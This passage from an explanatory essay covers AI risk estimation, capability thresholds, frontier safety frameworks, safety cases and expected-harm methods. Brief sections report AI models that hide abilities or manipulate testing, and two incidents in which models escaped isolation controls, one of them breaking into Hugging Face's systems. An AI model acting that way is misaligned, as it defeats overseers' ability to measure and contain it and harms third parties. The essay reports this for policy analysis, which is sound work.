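The baseline came from mostly pre-2024 data, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each risk model. To estimate what AI adds, the team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. It then asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI model that could solve one of these tasks and all the easier ones. The answers link benchmark scores to probabilities, so the team can use a new AI model's score to estimate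 the probability without asking the experts again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports an earlier test of the idea with one benchmark and one step.

The team approached 43 human experts, and nine of them supplied the estimates for one risk model, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates, twice. For the other eight risk models, the team asked the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for anything implausible.

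In seven of the nine risk models, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 caused more expected damage than attackers without AI. The proportional increase was largest for the amateurs' fraudulent emails. In all nine models, expected damage was higher with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks than with the October 2025 AI. The estimates for the more capable AI may now be the better guide, because AI systems have improved so much since October 2025. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine models.

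The two exceptions were espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected damage fell. Claude attributed this to AI tools of the time, which it said would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent fall comes from Claude giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values that had raised the baseline's average.

The ranges are wide, and they mostly widen as the assumed AI gets more capable. In the small-business case, the human experts' average was higher than three quarters of their own simulated results, because a minority of very high values pulled it up. The experts' estimate of how much AI increases the damage was much larger than Claude's, sometimes more than ten times as large. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes 70%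 lower. Since Claude supplied the numbers for the other eight risk models, those may be too low.

Some answers were clearly wrong. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Claude sometimes predicted that an AI model would help less if it could solve harder tasks, even though the instructions said that such a model could also solve all the easier ones.

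In 2026 Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware exercise with panels of two other AI models. They traced a persistent gap between the human and AI estimates to a question that left unclear what the experts should take as given, much as labels like "catastrophic" can leave unclear what people are estimating. When they clarified the question and asked again, the estimates were consistent.

SaferAI is now applying its method to biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts in this area have no comparable record of past attacks to draw on.

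### Whether the numbers are false precision

A figure like $125 million a year looks far more exact than the guesses behind it, and readers tend to remember it without the caveats. Jackson and colleagues warn that when the data is poor, small changes in badly supported inputs can change the results greatly. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

SaferAI replies that people who avoid numbers are still guessing. A company that says its model gives criminals no "significant" help has made a judgment about how many more attacks would succeed. One reader might take the word to rule out a 10% increase and another a tenfold one, and both could think they agreed. Giving numbers would show them that they disagree. A numerical prediction can also turn out to be wrong, while almost any outcome is compatible with "significant". If experts predict ten times as much damage and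 nothing changes, a reviewer can ask what went wrong.

SaferAI's preferred precedent is WASH-1400, a 1975 study that estimated the probability of accidents at American nuclear reactors. Critics attacked it, and the regulator rejected some of its findings in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events. This shows that a contested calculation can still direct attention to the right risks, though not that its probabilities were accurate. Advocates of a method also tend to remember its successes more than its failures.

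A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* accepted numerical estimates but objected to calculating total harm from many smaller estimates. More criminals may join in if an attack proves very profitable, and companies may spend more on defense if losses rise, so multiplying the separate estimates may not give the right total. The commenter would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect in a year and have them explain their reasoning. If experts agree on every small question but not on the total, they must disagree with the structure of the risk model, and the assessor has hidden that disagreement by choosing the structure for them.

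SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that with a broad question each expert may imagine a different attack. A single total also doesn't show which safeguard would help most. But SaferAI conceded that it might lose the benefit of better answers to narrow questions when it combines them. It would like to ask experts for the total as well and compare that with the combined estimate, which seems the best way to settle the argument.

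GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines the two approaches to study destructive software that spreads by itself. GovAI broke the risk into attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage, and also asked a small group of experts and forecasters about the overall outcome. When the group assumed that AI had made the hardest step widely achievable, their median probability of at least one worm doing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median for total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

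There is a strong case for writing the guesses down, but how much to trust the total depends on whether anyone has checked it against something other than expert opinion.

### Evidence that could test an estimate

Records of real attacks can test these estimates, but only slowly when successful attacks are rare. In the invented example, AI raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.2 a year to 0.45. If that is right, the chance of seeing none in five years is still about 10%, compared with about 37% if AI made no difference. Five years without a successful attack would count against the higher estimate but not rule it out. The number of attempts is easier to check, because the difference between 20 and 30 a year soon becomes clear if victims report them.

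GovAI concludes that data on cybercrime is too incomplete to show gradual increases caused by AI, and the example's $125 million would be only 0.025% of the estimated worldwide total. Jackson and colleagues add that incident records rarely show what part AI played. As more attackers use AI routinely, researchers will also find it harder to measure how attackers perform without it.

Uplift trials avoid that problem by giving AI to some people and not to others. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 security testers eight hours each to look for weaknesses in identical practice networks. They paired testers with similar experience and randomly chose one in each pair to have access to an AI assistant. The testers with AI made more valid findings and covered more of the network, although the highest individual score went to someone without it. The same AI working alone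 never got a foothold on the internal machines, so testing only the AI would have understated how much it could help a person.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial with a similar design and 153 novices. Such a trial can test one or two steps of a pathway, but it can't show how many criminals will attempt it or how much damage they will do. It also tests only the AI available at the time, and researchers can't recruit a hostile government's best hackers as participants.

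Assessors can check the forecasting records of the people or AI models that supply the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz hid some results of AI systems on three security benchmarks and asked panels of AI models to predict them from the rest. The two leading models were off by about 5 percentage points on average. But across all the models, the predicted ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so a careful assessor would widen them.

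Predicting a benchmark score is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do. A tougher test would be to ask the experts to predict the result of an uplift trial before it starts, then give more weight to those who came closest.

### How to spot a bad estimate

A reviewer can find many weak estimates without knowing much about cybersecurity. The easiest fault to see is a single figure with no range. If there is a range, the reviewer should check what it covers, because a range covering the middle half of the simulated results is much narrower than a 90% interval. Neither range accounts for the possibility that the assessor left out an important pathway.

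A reader should next look for a sensitivity test, in which the assessor changes one input at a time to see how much the answer changes. Suppose a company has decided to add safeguards if its AI model would cause more than $100 million of extra damage a year. The extra damage is $125 million at a success rate of 1.5% but $95 million at 1.3%, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points determines whether the company adds them. Nobody can estimate a criminal's success rate that precisely, so the company should not base its decision on this calculation alone. The test should also cover the structure of the risk model. Raising the probability of each of the four steps from 30% to 35% would less than double the chance of success, but dropping the assumption that the steps are independent could multiply it by 37.

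Estimates from one group of experts deserve suspicion even when the group is large, because people with the same training and employer may make the same mistakes. Five experts simulated by one AI model are closer to one opinion than to five. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to ask AI models how dangerous AI models are, and they expect policymakers to trust such estimates less than human ones, even when they are equally accurate. A reviewer can ask for estimates from a second group, ideally including someone who doubts the risk and someone who thinks others underrate it, and can ask to see each group's answers as well as the average.

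The last fault is presenting a capability score as a risk. The tasks in Cybench have known solutions and nobody defending them, so an AI model that solves 55% of them does not give an attacker a 55% chance of breaking into a company.

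## Setting capability thresholds and judging whether a model has crossed one

A capability score is a poor estimate of risk, but a developer can still use it to trigger precautions. The developer decides in advance to add certain safeguards or stop if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. A published policy built on such capability thresholds is called a frontier safety framework. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on GovAI's blog, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

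*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, compares twelve policies from companies as different as Amazon, xAI and the South Korean firm Naver. The common elements it lists include capability thresholds, protection against theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and controls on access to the model and its behavior after release.

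The if-then rule seems to avoid the argument over labels. People who disagree about whether the chemical plant release is a catastrophe or whether only extinction counts can still watch a model attack a practice network and agree on whether it broke in. They don't need to estimate how many criminals would use the model or how much damage they would do.

Anthropic hoped the thresholds would also create agreement. According to a February 2026 post (Anthropic, 2026), the company originally planned to add safeguards if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon from start to finish, and to use its test results to persuade other developers and governments to act too. By its own account, this mostly didn't happen.

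### How the argument about harm comes back

People choose which capabilities get a threshold by considering the harm those capabilities could cause. Chess ability doesn't get one, for example, even though chess programs can beat every human. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives the industry's definition, which covers capabilities that could pose "unacceptable levels of risk to society" without effective safeguards. People who disagree about what is unacceptable will want different thresholds.

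OpenAI and Anthropic already differ on whether to set capability thresholds for hacking. OpenAI has them, and in September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the highest, "Critical". Anthropic's policy has none, and in February 2026 the company removed the policy's remaining references to cyber operations. It gave no reason in the policy. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think cyberattacks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

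That would fit the two companies' definitions. A cyberattack could reach OpenAI's dollar figure for "severe harm" without killing anyone, but might fall far short of the existential threats that Anthropic gives as an example of catastrophic risk. If Williams and Freund are right, whether hacking skill triggers any response under Anthropic's main policy has depended on the meaning of "catastrophic". The omission looks odd given Amodei's warning in September that AI agents might take over the internet, although Anthropic does deal with legally defined risks in separate documents.

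Capability thresholds can also miss harm that comes from how people use a system. The maintenance agent at the chemical plant would get in with a password from an old file. That takes much less skill than OpenAI's Critical threshold describes, but the release would still kill 60 people. In the hospital example, the danger grows because staff forget how to work without the software, even if the software stays the same.

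Anthropic partly allows for this by setting "capability or usage" thresholds. One of them covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. An assessor can't determine whether a system meets that threshold by testing the model alone.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a limit on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies first define a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size. For example, a threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. The company would then work out which abilities would take the risk over that limit and make those its capability thresholds. It would rely mainly on the capability thresholds for everyday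 decisions, because abilities are easier to measure than risk.

The invented extortion example from the previous section shows how this could work. Each successful attack does $500 million of damage, and the expected damage without AI is $100 million a year. Suppose a regulator prohibits any model from adding more than $100 million a year to that expected damage. Experts predict that criminals with AI would make 30 attempts a year, and that their success rate would depend on the hardest task the model can solve in a four-task test.

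| Hardest task the model can solve | Success rate | Expected damage per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1.1% | $165 million | $65 million |
| Task 2 | 1.2% | $180 million | $80 million |
| Task 3 | 1.4% | $210 million | $110 million |
| Task 4 | 1.8% | $270 million | $170 million |

The capability threshold is therefore the ability to solve Task 3. The table also shows that a model able to solve Task 4 would need safeguards that remove at least $70 million, or about 41%, of the added damage.

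Small changes in the estimates would move the threshold. If criminals made only 25 attempts a year, a model could solve Task 3 and stay under the limit, so the threshold would move up to Task 4. With 35 attempts, it would move down to Task 2. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds but not strictly determine it.

They give several reasons for setting risk thresholds. A company that fixes its limit beforehand will find it harder to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. A common limit also helps the company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers and leaves it free to replace a safeguard when a better one comes along. But AI risk estimates are still unreliable, and a strict limit gives a company a reason to produce artificially low ones. Someone must also decide how to weigh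 harms against benefits and how much safeguards may cost.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit. The $100 million in the example is as much a value judgment as the word "catastrophic", but a critic can see it and argue for $10 million instead. If a company chooses a threshold privately, the critic may not know what limit the company had in mind, or whether it had one.

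Koessler and colleagues also discuss thresholds for computing power, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act. They would use these only to pick out models for closer study, because regulators can measure computing power early but it is a crude guide to risk.

### The frameworks at three developers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has four thresholds:

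- AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.
- AI systems in high-stakes roles could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, with no way to undo it.
- AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research.

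Anthropic pairs each threshold with two responses, one it plans to carry out whatever its competitors do and another it recommends for the whole industry. These can differ widely. For the sabotage threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities and behavior, its monitoring and the overall risk, while it recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too but doesn't guarantee it.

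OpenAI uses two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". It will not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and at "Critical" it also requires such safeguards during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) likewise starts by identifying capability levels at which models need additional protection. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison published on the forum LessWrong, company bodies review and approve a response plan when a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold.

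| Framework | Response to a crossing | Who decides | Harm it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Weapons: keep or extend current protections. Sabotage: publish an account of the risk. Automated research: complete security and monitoring projects | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Catastrophic", with no figure |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
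| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A response plan | Bodies such as its AGI Safety Council | "Severe" risk |

OpenAI's harm figures make it easier for an outsider to object that a threshold is in the wrong place. The figures alone aren't enough to determine the right place, because Koessler and colleagues' method also requires a limit on the acceptable likelihood of the harm.

### Making the decision

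A developer has to test the model, allow for error, interpret the results, choose safeguards and get approval. OpenAI went through most of these steps in public with Astra in August and September 2026.

Testers have to try hard to bring out what a model can do, because a half-hearted test will make the model look safer than it is. In its online policy history, Anthropic (2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

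A developer also needs a safety margin, because a model can improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning roughly that tests should give warning well before further training took a model over the threshold. The company later conceded that it couldn't predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques.

A simpler margin is to act as though the model has already crossed the threshold. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk. In August 2026, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training on Astra because the model might reach the Critical threshold, before the company was sure that it had.

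Experts then have to decide what the results mean. To meet OpenAI's threshold, a model must be able to find new security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance. No test can determine how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they must be. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra met the threshold.

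Developers also need evidence that their safeguards work. According to Constantin, OpenAI introduced monitoring that examines a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. A developer should also measure how often such a monitor misses problems, because a fast alarm is of little use if the monitor misses most of them.

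OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### How the judgment goes wrong

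Tests become less informative once most models pass them. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could really help someone make a weapon. A model that could help would pass a knowledge quiz 99% of the time, and one that merely knows a lot of biology would pass 90% of the time. A pass would raise the assessor's estimate only from 30% to 32%, while a fail would cut it to 4%, so the quiz is much more useful for ruling out the danger than for confirming it.

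Anthropic calls this problem a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

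Vague wording makes a threshold hard to apply, even with good tests. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how much help is "significant", so two experts could read the same trial and disagree about whether the model had crossed the first threshold.

Anthropic has tried to make its threshold for AI research more exact. In February 2026 the test was whether AI could compress two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the growth in AI abilities or the productivity of researchers. In April the company clarified that it meant the growth in abilities. Version 3.4 gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Compressing two such years into one would yield an improvement of about 81 times (9 × 9).

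A model also meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. These definitions are much better, but they still require some judgment. The doubling counts only if it is "plausible" that automated research, rather than extra staff or computers, caused a substantial part of it.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. It could hide an ability or act more cautiously than in ordinary use, and either would make a low score misleading. Anthropic acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It adds that, by the time AI automates much research, AI systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety. Assessors can also look for signs of dangerous ability in ordinary use, but they may then discover it only after something has gone wrong.

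During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had no plans to release the model, so a rule requiring safeguards only before release would not have helped.

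Finally, the developer may not want to find that its model has crossed a threshold. If a crossing requires expensive safeguards or a pause, even honest staff have a reason to keep testing or to read the wording narrowly when a result is ambiguous. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy.

Shortly before the rewrite, on February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company replaced that threshold with a higher one. It had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it wasn't hiding the problem, but critics could reasonably ask whether it would have raised the threshold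 if crossing it had no consequences.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. The company described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this wording as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 removed it on February 24, 2026.

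Anthropic said that parts of the original plan had worked. The policy had led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and it had put its ASL-3 protections into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the first version, and California, New York and the EU had since begun to require such documents by law.

It then gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a danger had arrived. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to build the later safeguards alone. For instance, the research organization RAND described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

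The policy also argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument may be right, but every developer could use it to justify continuing, and if they all did, none would pause.

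The old promise was also less firm because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It has also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

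The main replacement for the old commitment is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For each pathway to catastrophe that Anthropic considers, the report must describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

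Anthropic's reports are closer to a full risk assessment than to a list of capability scores. Anthropic has described them as quantifying risk, but the policy requires only reasoning and conclusions, so a report could comply without giving a probability. The policy also gives no figure for "catastrophic", so a reader might learn that the risk is "low" without knowing how probable the harm is or how much harm counts as catastrophic.

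If Anthropic concludes that the AI industry as a whole poses a high risk but that its own models add little to it, its report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide whether to go ahead. But if this argument plays a major part in the decision, the report must also be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

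Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their criticisms. The trust can also request a review at any time. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public safety goals, but Anthropic says these are not hard commitments.

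Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to these changes. They argue that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed people in a way that a report of high risk would not. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything in return. And they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

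On reflection they became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind, or keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option and note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. They had doubted that it would ever pause anyway.

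Admitting that a promise is weak is better than pretending it is strong, but Anthropic had a fourth option, which was to keep the pause commitment and let an outside body decide when it applied. That would have addressed the incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, though not the fear of falling behind. Anthropic argues that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for such outside review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them.

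They also argued that, if the problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company called in June 2026 for governments to have the power to block risky models. The draft bill that leaked in October would have required the US government to go to court to use such a power.

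### Asking for an argument that the system is safe

Anthropic now recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" for safety rather than adopt a fixed set of safeguards at each level. This is similar to using safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries.

When the evidence is unclear, an if-then rule lets a developer continue until someone shows that the model has crossed the threshold, while a safety case requires the developer to stop until it can show that the system is safe enough. The contractor at the chemical plant, for example, would have to argue that its agent cannot open the valves. It might offer network plans showing no connection between the office and the controls, along with the results of attempts to reach the controls from the office network. A critic could then ask whether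 anyone had checked for a forgotten cable between the two.

OpenAI has been moving in this direction since the Hugging Face incident. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it had decided that the framework, which mostly dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models develop unexpected complexity at each new level of ability.

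In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

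During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent a model from causing harm. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behavior. A threshold that applied only to public release would not cover either stage.

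Some of the new safeguards are easy to check. On September 20 an AI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. The company now says it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An outsider could test that claim by timing it, which isn't possible for a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

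Safety cases don't settle the dispute over severity, because someone still has to decide what counts as safe enough. Google DeepMind's safety case ruled out severe harm without defining it. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

### Hazard levels set by government

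*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, would have government agencies, rather than developers, choose the thresholds by defining a common scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The proposal bases this scale on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories.

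The National Institute of Standards and Technology would work on the scale with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defense, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test its levels against real incidents and publish the levels within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as federal supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

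This would address two of the problems above. A company could no longer drop hacking from its list because it had a narrower idea of catastrophe, and the people judging whether a model had crossed a threshold would no longer work for the company that bore the consequences. Developers who objected to a threshold could argue publicly with the agencies.

A model's danger is harder to measure than that of nuclear or biological material. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and identify a virus, and neither behaves differently when an inspector is present. A model might, and its danger also depends on its tools, its users and what it can reach. Six months is a short time to write definitions that Anthropic has revised repeatedly since 2023, and one of its laboratory trials took long enough for new models to overtake it. The agencies could publish a rough first version and correct it after incidents,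 but they would need enough staff to keep up.

British legislators have reached a similar view of where to begin. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks" first in its list of gaps, ahead of independent checks on safety claims and a power to stop dangerous development.

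### Whether another team could repeat the judgment

Running a capability test is easier than judging what the result means. Two teams can usually agree on the score, but they are more likely to disagree about how much help is "significant" or whether a practice network resembles a real one.

A developer could check how clearly a threshold is worded before relying on it by giving two groups the same test results and asking each to decide independently whether the model has crossed the threshold. If they often disagree, the wording needs work. A quicker check is to ask several experts to write down, before the tests begin, which result would convince them that the model had crossed it. Their written answers would also make it harder to move the threshold afterwards.

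Where the evidence remains ambiguous, assessors can add the safeguards unless they can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with its ASL-3 protections and considered the burden reasonable. The approach is cautious and fairly easy to repeat. But once every new model can pass the quick tests, assessors can't rule out a crossing for any of them, and the threshold no longer helps them tell dangerous models from safe ones.

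## Calculating expected harm as other hazard fields do

Even when every new model passes the same tests, a regulator can ask how much harm each one is likely to do. Insurers, laboratory safety experts and economists answer such questions by calculating expected harm.

### The formula and the loss curve

With n possible outcomes, the expected harm E is

E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome over a set period, usually a year, and each h is its harm. The figures below are invented and assume that at most one of the three events happens in a year.

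| Outcome | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance per year of at least that many deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent causes a chemical release | 1 in 10 | 60 | 10.101% | 6 |
| An AI-assisted attack cuts off power in winter | 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.101% | 50 |
| Someone uses AI to start a pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 0.001% | 1,000 |

The total is 1,056 expected deaths a year, and the pandemic accounts for 95% of them. An assessor who left out every event rarer than 1 in 10,000 would miss nearly all of these deaths.

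Plotting the fourth column against deaths gives a loss exceedance curve, which shows the yearly chance of losses at or above each size. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve for a one-year period. The area under the curve equals the expected harm.

As with the ship's accidents, nobody needs a severity label to fill in this table, because every outcome enters by its size and probability.

The sum contains a value judgment, because it treats 100 million deaths as 100 million times as bad as one. Someone who agrees with Parfit about extinction would want to give the largest losses extra weight. An assessor can add such a weight, provided readers can see it and remove it.

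### How insurers model storms and earthquakes

An insurer's hurricane model simulates thousands of years of storms, based on past storms and the physics of weather. For each storm, it estimates the wind speed at every insured building, the damage that wind would do to that type of building, and the share of the damage the insurer would pay for. An earthquake model does the same with fault ruptures and ground shaking.

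If losses exceed $2 billion in 100 of 10,000 simulated years, the yearly chance of a loss that large is 1%. The insurer uses the average yearly loss to help set its premiums, and the largest simulated losses to help decide how much money to hold for a very bad year.

These models still depend on assumptions about the largest events. But storms and earthquakes happen often enough for insurers to compare much of the curve with real claims, and physics helps them extend it beyond those claims.

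### A dispute over laboratory accidents

Research on dangerous viruses is a closer comparison to AI, because laboratory accidents are on record but the feared pandemic is not. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the expected deaths from experiments that make viruses spread more easily.

They started with four infections of workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They then assumed a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such experiments, they put the deaths from a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, and the expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million for each year that one laboratory did the work.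 (The two lowest inputs actually multiply to 200.)

Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such experiments on flu in ferrets, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that these figures ignored his laboratory's precautions. He started from the same accident reports but noted that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, then divided the risk several more times. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed each step.

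| Reason for a lower risk | Fouchier divides by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccines and antiviral drugs | About 14 | Many workers in the accident records already had such protection, so this counts it twice |
| Treated workers shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more likely, and only if someone notices the infection in time |
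| Quarantine | 100 | No data supports the number |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 | The purpose of the experiments was to learn about spread between humans |

Together these steps divide the risk by almost 3 million. Fouchier concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk "negligible". Without the two factors of 100, the figure would be 3.3 million years.

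Lipsitch and Inglesby were more convincing on several points. Finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is close to the 0.2% they had used. They also cited three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff had sent out dangerous material believing it was safe. Airtight cabinets in the sending laboratory could not protect workers who received the material elsewhere. Still, they agreed that extra precautions deserved some credit and left impartial assessors to decide how much.

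A later study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific covered all such research in the United States. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, it estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of an accidental pandemic, and 4 million to 80 million deaths from an escaped natural flu virus. Multiplying the two gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year, still a thousandfold range.

The two sides in the 2015 exchange did not reach agreement, but both could point to the step they disputed, and neither needed to define a catastrophe. Researchers could test several of the steps, for example by measuring how much virus vaccinated and treated patients shed.

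### Pricing disasters that have not happened

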